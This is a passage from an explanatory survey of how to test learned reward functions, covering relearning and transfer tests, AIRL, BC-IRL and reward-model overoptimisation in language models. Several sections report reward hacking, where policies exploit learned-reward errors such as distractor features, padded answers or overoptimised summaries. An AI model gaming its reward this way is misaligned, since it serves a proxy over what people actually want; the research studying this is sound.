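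With a larger budget, the original policies earned higher true returns, but the retrained policies earned lower ones. A shortage of labels cannot explain this, because the number of comparisons was the same at every budget. The task was not too hard for the algorithm either, since new policies learned better from the low-budget rewards. However, the 50 retrained policies per budget were trained on only ten rewards, so the evidence is closer to ten independent results than to fifty.

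McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the clips that the judge had compared. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips had a high true reward, while in one with 1 million they covered the whole range more evenly. They hypothesise that a well-trained policy supplies mostly clips of competent running, so the reward model overfits to these and learns little about how to get from flailing to running, which is what a new policy has to learn. One could test this directly by adding clips of bad running to the data from longer runs and seeing whether retraining improves.

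The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal, where training the original policy for longer did not significantly harm retraining. The new policies did slightly better than the originals. McKinney and colleagues suspect that such a small task allows few outcomes between complete success and complete failure.

Another experiment changed the reward model but not the data collection. In a 20 × 20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Over 20 seeds, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with an ensemble of five. Each network in the ensemble was fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons, and the ensemble's reward was the average of their normalised outputs. They computed the new policies directly from the frozen rewards instead of training them by trial and error,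 which could have failed.

With a single network, some new policies did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so scoring only them would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

The original policies spend most of their time inside, so the comparisons hardly constrain the reward outside, and a network may give some outside cell a very high score by accident. Optimising a new policy on that reward steers it towards such cells. Suppose that the outside room has 200 cells with a true reward of 0, that the network's errors there are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and that the best inside cell has a reward of 10. Any given outside cell has a 0.6% chance of scoring above 10,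 but the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 71%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 4/√5, or about 1.8, and the chance that any of the 200 cells scores above 10 to about two in a million. Real networks fitted to overlapping data make similar errors, so averaging them helps less.

McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter training of the original policy may not help in larger tasks, and that the failures in Atari may have another cause.

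### Failures with broad data

A narrow original policy cannot be to blame for the failures that Tien and colleagues found, because they had no original policy. They learned each reward from a fixed set of runs by an expert that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, so the data ranged from excellent to hopeless. Policies trained on these rewards still did badly:

| Task | Learned return, trained on learned reward | Learned return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on learned reward | True return, trained on true reward |
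|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding a patient | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching an itch | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks the learned reward ranked the bad policy above the good one. HalfCheetah was a partial exception, because the learned reward scored the two policies about equally with 7,140 comparisons. With 52,326 it scored the good one higher, so the remaining failure came from policy training. Broad data may have helped, consistent with McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis, but Tien and colleagues credit the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

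One cause of the failures was distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. In the reaching task, these include joint angles and joint speeds. Giving the reward model more of them made the resulting policy worse, and removing them all improved it drastically. Joint speed was very slightly correlated with reward in the training runs, so the model gave it a small positive weight. This hardly mattered for those runs, but even a small weight produces a large reward if the arm spins fast enough. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there, the signed distance to the mouth, affects the true reward.

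A reward model can learn to reward the intended goal with one random seed and a distractor with another. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a task in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid containing lava. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is as good a sign of success as being at the goal. With standard preference learning, the true return averaged 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some reward models learned to reward the goal and others calm water. Chen and colleagues raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0 by choosing the most informative runs to compare and sorting them into a complete ranking. They describe the statistical evidence for the method's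 advantage across their tasks as not particularly strong.

Tien and colleagues found that a small amount of noise in the preferences led to far worse policies than perfect labels did. Their simulated person chose randomly with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. The resulting reward models still predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as those trained on perfect labels. Models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. The argument that people's mistakes help to determine the reward assumes unlimited comparisons.

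Partial observation produced the largest drop. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model's inputs included what happened to the food, and the policy had a true return of 126.1 and a success rate of 97.3%. (The same task gave −27.4 in the table above, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.) Without that information, the return was −120.8 and the success rate was 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food.

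A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot could therefore feed the patient without seeing the food, as long as the reward used in training reflected whether the food had arrived. The restricted reward also led the robot much further from the behaviour in the reward's training data. Tien and colleagues estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the steps in that data and the steps the policy took. It was 4.7 with the full view and 45.7 with the restricted one.

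Tien and colleagues also tried collecting feedback during training, which had worked for Ibarz and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new runs from the latest policy, added comparisons involving those runs, and updated both the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. Feedback during training evidently doesn't always fix the errors in the reward that a policy can exploit, though the two studies' tasks and training procedures differ too much to say why it worked in Atari.

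### Work since 2025

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the relearning test to rewards of a different kind. Their method starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + learned correction.

New policies trained with different seeds on repaired rewards were near optimal in traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. The repair method pulls the correction towards zero wherever the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly. This may reduce the accidental high scores that ruined retraining in the two-room grid.

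Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained the new policies for longer than the original ones. This improved the result in the pandemic task, but performance deteriorated in glucose monitoring with substantially more training. They therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as when the reward was repaired. That is sensible for anyone using the method, but it means a repaired reward may be safe only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

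Other recent work changes how the reward is learned. *SR-Reward* (2025) drops the adversarial classifier and separates reward learning from policy learning, though both still happen at the same time. This stops the policy's progress from narrowing the reward's data, but only retraining can show whether a new policy learns well from the learned reward. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) widens the data by designing varied environments and asking for preferences in each, and reports better performance in test environments.

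### Is a good original policy enough?

A user who wanted a running robot and has one may not care whether its reward could train another. McKinney and colleagues accept that a user who needs only a passable policy in the exact training environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward. But they argue that a method that produces only such a policy has learned a policy from preferences, using the reward as a training aid, and should not count as having learned a reward function.

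The distinction matters in practice when developers want to reuse the reward, for example with a more powerful algorithm or a different type of network. In the maze, replacing the original policy with a new one trained on the same reward would have lowered the true return from about −5 to −27 or worse.

Whether a new policy can be trained on the frozen reward also affects the case for learning rewards at all. Russell's argument depends on a learned reward staying useful when circumstances change. The original policy's success is not evidence of this, because it tests the reward only on the behaviour that the policy and reward were fitted to together. If a new policy cannot learn the old task from the reward in the old environment, there is little reason to trust that reward in a new environment.

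## Testing the reward in a changed environment

A transfer test is a relearning test in a different environment. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, changes the environment, trains a new policy there and scores it with the true reward. The experimenter might change the starting positions, the layout, the effects of actions or the robot's body, and then calculates regret relative to the best policy for the changed environment, not the old expert.

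Suppose someone locks the office in the parcel task. A robot that copies the old policy walks into the corridor and pushes at the locked door forever, for a true return of 0. The true reward is still 10 for the office and 6 for the front door. A robot trained from scratch on this reward learns that it can't reach the office and leaves the parcel at the front door, for a return of 6. This is Russell's argument for learning a reward instead of copying the expert.

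A copied policy has the same problem in the two mazes that Gleave and colleagues used. The wall is in a different place in the second maze, and policies trained in the first run straight into it.

### Two rewards that only slippery ground tells apart

Gleave and colleagues also designed two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, the two have the same optimal policy, which is to walk along the middle row. Someone who learned Path when the true reward was Cliff would therefore measure zero regret, however many runs they evaluated.

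The optimal policies differ once the agent has a substantial chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, falling off the middle row on one side carries a penalty of 4, while walking along the top row carries a penalty of only 1. An agent that never slips has no reason to take the detour along the top row. Ignoring what happens after a fall, the detour becomes worthwhile when the chance of falling from the middle row exceeds one in four. An agent trained on Path would not take the detour, and the error would show up in its regret.

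### Averaging over random environments

One way to avoid relying on a single change is to generate many environments at random. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, used 100 of them and computed an averaged, normalised value loss:

value loss = (1/N) Σₙ [Vₙ(π\*ₙ) − Vₙ(π̂ₙ)] / Vₙ(π\*ₙ).

N is the number of environments, here 100. Environment n has its own transition probabilities and its own discount factor γₙ. Vₙ(π) is the expected true return of policy π in that environment, where the best policy is π\*ₙ for the true reward and π̂ₙ for the learned reward. The difference in brackets is the regret, and dividing it by the best achievable value gives the share of value lost. A loss of 0 means the learned reward led to optimal behaviour in every environment, and a loss of 0.5 means its policies lost half the achievable value on average.

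Varying the discount factor can expose errors that testing with a single value would miss. Suppose a learned reward function assigns the correct reward of 10 to the office but assigns 8 instead of 6 to the front door. With γ = 0.9, the office is worth 9 and the robot goes there, which is correct. With γ = 0.5, the office is worth 5 and the robot uses the front door, which is also correct. With γ = 0.7, the office is worth 7, which is more than the front door's true reward of 6 but less than its learned reward of 8. The robot therefore picks the front door and loses 1/7, or 0.14, of the achievable value. The average loss over the three discount factors is only 0.05, so the worst case is worth reporting too.

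Unlike the normalised return in the second section, this normalisation doesn't subtract the return of a random policy, so the result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. A regret of 3 gives a normalised loss of 0.33 when the best return is 9, but only 0.03 if 100 is added to every return. If the best return is zero or negative, the ratio is meaningless.

Yao and colleagues used the measure to study experts who want the same thing but plan over different horizons, such as physicians who wean patients off ventilators more or less aggressively. An algorithm that doesn't know the experts' discount factors has to infer them together with the reward. In a toy problem with four states and two experts, Yao and colleagues tried pairs of discount factors across the range from 0 to 1. For each pair of distinct values, they found a reward that reproduced both experts' policies exactly. Yet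 in the random environments, about 40% of these rewards had a value loss above 0.5, which means losing more than half the value.

With three experts, the two new algorithms usually did much better. In the toy problem, one had a loss of 0.009 and the other had a loss of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, the losses were 0.039 and 0.040. In a grid with a cliff, both losses were zero.

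These results come from solving each environment for its best policy, so failed training is not a concern. However, Yao and colleagues varied the discount factor and the chance that a move goes in the wrong direction in the two grids, but left the goals and the cliff in place. The experts in the cliff grid already slipped on one move in ten. A loss of zero there is good evidence that the learned reward still works when slips are more or less frequent, but not that it would work in a new layout.

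### The case for state-only rewards

A reward that worked perfectly in the old building can also fail because of the locked office. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, the method that did so badly in the maze relearning tests. The paper showed that AIRL's simplest form learns each action's advantage, meaning how far the action falls short of the best one available in the same state.

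In the parcel task, stepping into the corridor and going on to the office both have an advantage of 0, because they are the best actions. Using the front door has an advantage of 6 − 9 = −3, and turning back in the corridor has an advantage of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. (Fu and colleagues' agents also earn a bonus for varied behaviour, which this example leaves out.) These advantages work as rewards in the old building, since the route to the office earns 0 and every other route earns less. But when the office is locked, pushing at its door still earns 0 and using the front door still earns −3. A new policy trained on this reward therefore pushes at the office door forever, as the copied policy does.

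The advantage is the true reward plus potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential. This shaping would be harmless if the reward depended on where the robot actually ended up. With the potentials from the first section (2 for the hall and 4 for the corridor), a push at the locked door would then earn 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. The front door would give a return of 4, and no route through the corridor would give more than 2.86. Shaping causes trouble when the reward depends only on state and action, because each action's reward then includes the potential of the place where the action used to lead.

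Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. They proved that a learned reward is disentangled for all transition probabilities under these conditions:

- The true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the current state.
- The learned reward makes the right policy optimal in the training environment.
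- The training environment has enough different transitions to separate any sum f(s) + g(s′) into the part that depends on the current state and the part that depends on the next.

Shaping depends on the change between two states, so a state-only reward cannot express it. Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all transition probabilities. This is correct for rewards that depend on state and action, but too strong for rewards that also depend on the actual next state. Ng, Harada and Russell had already proved that potential shaping, which uses the next state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are.

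The full version of AIRL applies this argument by splitting what the classifier learns into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

During training, h can capture the shaping, and the experimenter then discards h and keeps g as the reward. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the ideal g is the true reward plus a constant. The constant matters only if the agent can affect when a run ends.

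A state-only reward can penalise an action only through its effect on the state. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also aims for transferable rewards, but it lets the reward depend on the action, a case that Fu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover. It builds the shaping potential from "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next.

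### Conflicting results for adversarial rewards

In their transfer experiments, Fu and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and gave AIRL only the expert's demonstrations. They then optimised the learned reward in an environment where actions had substantially different effects. Learned rewards that depended only on the state still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour. Methods that ignored shaping failed, as did generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a policy but no reusable reward. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, Fu and colleagues also recovered the true reward.

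Gleave and colleagues took their maze task from that study, and it also inspired their transfer test, but their results were very different:

| Reward used for training | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall | 95% interval, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (control) | −5.19 | −6.59 | −7.14 to −5.82 |
| Learned from true reward values | −5.47 | −6.30 | −6.83 to −5.63 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 | −5.22 to −4.88 |
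| AIRL, states only | −27.3 | −22.7 | −22.8 to −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −30.7 | −29.0 | −29.8 to −28.0 |

The state-only version did better than the other AIRL reward in both mazes, which is consistent with Fu and colleagues' argument, but it was still far below the control. Its higher return after the wall moved is not evidence of successful transfer, since the same misguided behaviour may reduce its return less in the second maze.

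The results in the original maze explain the disagreement. Fu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the learned reward makes the right policy optimal in the environment where it was learned. New policies trained on Gleave and colleagues' AIRL rewards failed even there, so either that assumption was false or PPO could not optimise the rewards. Neither explanation contradicts the theorem, but the returns show that a state-only design gives no protection if reward learning has already gone wrong. Moving the wall therefore matters little here, since the rewards had already failed in the original maze.

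Several differences in procedure could explain why AIRL worked in one study and not in the other. Fu and colleagues trained policies with trust region policy optimisation, an older relative of PPO. Gleave and colleagues used PPO and an existing implementation of AIRL, keeping its default settings except for the length of training, which they raised to 1 million steps. For the other two methods, they searched for good settings and trained for 5 and 10 million steps. They noted that AIRL's results varied a lot between seeds and that their aim was to evaluate measures of reward distance, not learning algorithms. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

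The return of −5.04 for comparisons does not fairly measure that method's advantage over AIRL. The comparison model received fresh batches of behaviour labelled using the true reward, while AIRL received 100,000 steps of expert behaviour and no labels for bad behaviour. The table shows that these particular AIRL rewards were unusable in both mazes, but it is weak evidence against AIRL in general.

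### New starting points and goals

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the agent's starting state and goal rather than the effects of its actions. They argue that AIRL and similar methods learn high rewards for the demonstrated states and low rewards for everything else. An agent optimising such a reward can reproduce the demonstrations, but the reward gives it little guidance when it starts somewhere new.

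BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. It first updates the policy to earn more of the current reward, then measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. It calculates how a small change to the reward would have altered the policy update, and adjusts the reward to bring the policy's actions closer to the expert's. Because the policy explores as it learns, the reward has to be useful beyond the demonstrated states.

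In the simplest test, a point moves across a plane to a goal at the centre. Szot and colleagues provided four demonstrations, which form an X. After learning the rewards, they used them to train new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the old ones. This training took 5 million steps, the same number as reward learning. Policies trained on the BC-IRL reward finished an average of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.03 for the old starting positions. With AIRL, the average distance rose from 0.08 to 0.53.

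The AIRL figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.78 over three seeds. More importantly, the distance fell to 0.08 when Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps. The AIRL reward peaked only 0.04 from the true goal but gave a distant agent little guidance on how to get there. The transfer test would therefore have made the reward look bad after 5 million steps, even though it looked nearly perfect after 15 million.

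A harder test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. Szot and colleagues then drew targets from larger cubes. Half the volume of a cube with sides of 0.25 metres lies inside the original one, so a policy could do quite well there without any transfer. In one version of the test they therefore excluded the original region, with these success rates:

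| Side of the larger cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Old AIRL policy | Policy copied directly from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 98% | 87% | 74% | 73% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 88% | 70% | 58% | 52% |
| 0.55 m | 78% | 34% | 49% | 42% | 39% |

In the two smaller cubes, training a new policy on either reward beat keeping any of the old policies, as expected from Russell's argument for learning rewards. In the largest cube, the new policy trained on the BC-IRL reward still beat all the old ones, but the one trained on the AIRL reward did slightly worse than the old AIRL policy, so a learned reward does not always transfer better than a policy. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, given what happened with the moving point. A control trained on the true reward would help to show how much of the drop to 78% was due to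 the difficulty of the task.

Relearning from AIRL rewards worked in these tasks, with new policies reaching 96% of the arm's original targets. This makes it more likely that the failure in Gleave and colleagues' maze came from the task or the training procedure than from a defect that all AIRL rewards share.

### Choosing the changes

Running the old policy in the changed environment can help show whether the change is large enough. If that policy still succeeds most of the time, as the robot arm's did in the 0.25-metre cube, a high score for a newly trained policy is only weak evidence that the reward transfers. It makes sense to run the relearning test in the original environment first, because the change can't have caused a failure there. The experimenter also has to train a new control policy in the changed environment.

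Some changes to the environment test the learned reward fairly but not the method that learned it. Suppose a new building has a parcel safe with a true reward of 20, and the old data contain nothing like it. A learned reward may well undervalue the safe, which anyone planning to use that reward in the new building needs to know. But the failure is no evidence that another method would have done better with the same data. Changed transition probabilities can cause the same problem, as with the slippery floor in the first section. To compare learning methods, the experimenter should choose changes about which the data contain some relevant information.

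Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to diagnose, while random changes make it harder to pick environments that favour a particular method. Either way, researchers should decide on the changes before they see any results. If they adjust a reward model after each transfer test, the test environments become part of its training, and the final score should come from new ones.

No finite set of environments can cover every possible deployment. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, has predictive power only for the transitions that occur during testing. If a reward passes in 100 environments drawn independently from a distribution, one can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 3% of environments from that distribution. This bound applies only to the distribution sampled. If none of the 100 environments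 has slippery ground, Path would pass every test as a substitute for Cliff.

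## How the score changes with the strength of optimisation

In the glucose monitoring task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied, new policies did well on the repaired reward after the usual number of training steps and worse after substantially more. A single measurement of regret would therefore have depended on when training stopped. The rollout method is more informative if the experimenter scores the policy at several strengths of optimisation and plots the scores as a curve.

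As language models are optimised more strongly against a learned reward, the true reward often rises and then falls. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons of summaries. They optimised policies to varying degrees against an early version of this reward model, then asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for the summaries fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. This is overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

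Drawing such a curve requires a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Training steps are comparable only within one algorithm with fixed settings, so researchers usually measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, using the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the optimised one, and the average is over the answers y that π gives to prompts x. All logarithms are natural. If the policy hasn't changed, KL is 0. If the starting policy gave a certain answer half the time and the optimised policy always gives it, KL is log 2, or 0.69.

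### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a language model's answers against a learned reward, and it requires no further training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

KL can be calculated from n. Rank every answer the model might give by its learned reward, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes an answer at position u n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, and for the best of n answers the average of log u is −1/n. This gives

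KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL | √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. The best of 1,000 samples is almost certain to be the good answer, so the true KL is 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that no two answers tie.

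The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in a hundred million, this bound is about 0.02. The formula is accurate for most long answers, but it can badly overstate KL for short ones, such as "yes" or "no".

The bound also depends on the direction of the comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, and a second bound of n − 1 − log n for the opposite direction, which averages over the starting policy's answers. For n = 1,000, the first bound is 5.91 and the second is 992.

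### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further from its starting point. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the learned reward r. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policies on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The average penalty over the policy's answers is β times KL. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and keeps it close to the answers that the reward model was trained on.

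The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and have learned rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives the first answer 73% of the time and has a KL of 0.11. With β = 0.25, it gives that answer 98% of the time and has a KL of 0.60. A smaller β therefore has the same kind of effect as a larger n, although a real training run may stop before it reaches the optimum.

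### Gold reward models

Fitting a formula to these curves takes many points, and each point needs enough human judgements to estimate a preference rate. To avoid the expense of collecting so many, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. Later researchers have adopted this design and the name "gold reward model".

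The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Gao and colleagues used it to score pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each of these reward models, with either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

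Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between reward models and between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula probably doesn't hold for very small changes to the policy, as Gao and colleagues note.

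The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives on curves they had already seen.

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and the fitted constants changed smoothly enough with model size that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold scores. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

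The KL penalty raised the learned reward that a policy reached at a given KL but left the gold score at that KL unchanged, so it affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even if the penalty only determines where on the curve a policy ends up, it can still be useful, since a developer may otherwise optimise far past the peak.

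They also found that KL is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. When they plotted the gold score against the learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Two reward models tested at the same KL have therefore undergone comparable optimisation only if the method was also the same.

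### Why the curve turns down

Random noise in the learned reward does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of learned reward then brings half a point of true reward on average. The policy's true reward is lower than its learned reward, but it still rises with more optimisation.

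Gao and colleagues mainly blame errors that appear as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the learned reward keeps rising.

More data of the same kind may not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model that cannot represent the true reward perfectly will learn the best approximation for the starting policy's answers. This is generally not the best approximation for an optimised policy's answers, however many comparisons the model is trained on.

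The proposed remedy is to pause training, refit the reward model with more weight on the old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers, and continue. It needs no new labels. In a summarisation task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with this method. But the method also relaxes the KL penalty by measuring it from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one random seed, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

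Collecting new comparisons is the more direct remedy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The gain may not appear in practice, since collecting feedback during training worked in Atari but not in Tien and colleagues' reaching task.

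### Rankings that reverse

The ranking of two learned rewards can depend on the strength of optimisation, because the gold score does. As an invented example, suppose the best-of-n formula holds with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for reward 1, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 for reward 2.

| d | KL | Answers per prompt (n) | Gold score, reward 1 | Gold score, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
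| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 1.60 |

Reward 1 is better for picking the best of 6 answers, and reward 2 is better for picking the best of 150. The curves cross at d = 1.33, or about 15 answers. A study that tested only one side of this point would find a clear winner but miss the reversal.

It is more useful to compare the two rewards at the same amount of optimisation, within the range the developer plans to use. Comparing their peak scores, 1.00 and 1.60, isn't enough to choose between them, because reward 2 reaches its peak only at 24 million answers per prompt, which nobody would generate. Stopping at the peak also requires knowing the gold score, and a developer who doesn't know it could easily overshoot. With reward 1, continuing to d = 4 would cancel the entire gain.

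### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They argue that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use. While K is below log M, optimisation is the limit and the gain grows with √K, or d, like the early part of the best-of-n curve. Above that, the data are the limit, and further optimisation only adds to the risk of overoptimisation.

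The formula comes from a simple model in which the true rewards of all answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, because the draws are independent, give no information about the rest. On average, the largest of m such draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the comparisons cannot gain much more than σ√(2 log 2M). A separate argument limits the gain from a KL of K to σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two limits applies.

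Real reward models generalise to answers that nobody compared. The model in the proof represents this only crudely, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They had a language model write 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. They tested which function of M best explained these peaks.

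For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely distinguish √log M from log M. The advantage of √log M was somewhat clearer for the larger reward models. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, √log M explained only 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model.

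With either function, extra data bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with log M. If the budget increases by as much as log M does, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many answers in best-of-n sampling.

The experiments test how the height of the peak depends on M, but not the full formula with K. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the benefit of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, rather than training policies by reinforcement learning. They leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future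 work.

### Stand-ins for the true reward

All of these gold scores come from a network that is itself an imperfect copy of human judgement. The error of a learned reward has two parts:

learned − true = (learned − gold) + (gold − true).

An experiment with a gold model measures the consequences of only the first part. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Suppose that people value a concise answer at 5 and a padded one at 3, but the gold model scores them 5 and 6. A reward model that learns perfectly from the gold model also scores them 5 and 6. Optimisation then replaces the concise answer with the padded one, so the gold score rises from 5 to 6 while the value to people falls from 5 to 3. The curve does not show this fall, because the reward model and the gold model make the same error. Using a reward model from a different model family, as Aouad and colleagues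 did, would not prevent this, because the reward model learns the error from the gold model's labels.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small reward model chose a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it chose a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose a pothole that allows water to damage passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, although most people would probably prefer the sponge. The gold score is correct by definition in an experiment about how one network imitates another, but it is weaker evidence of what people would think of the optimised policy.

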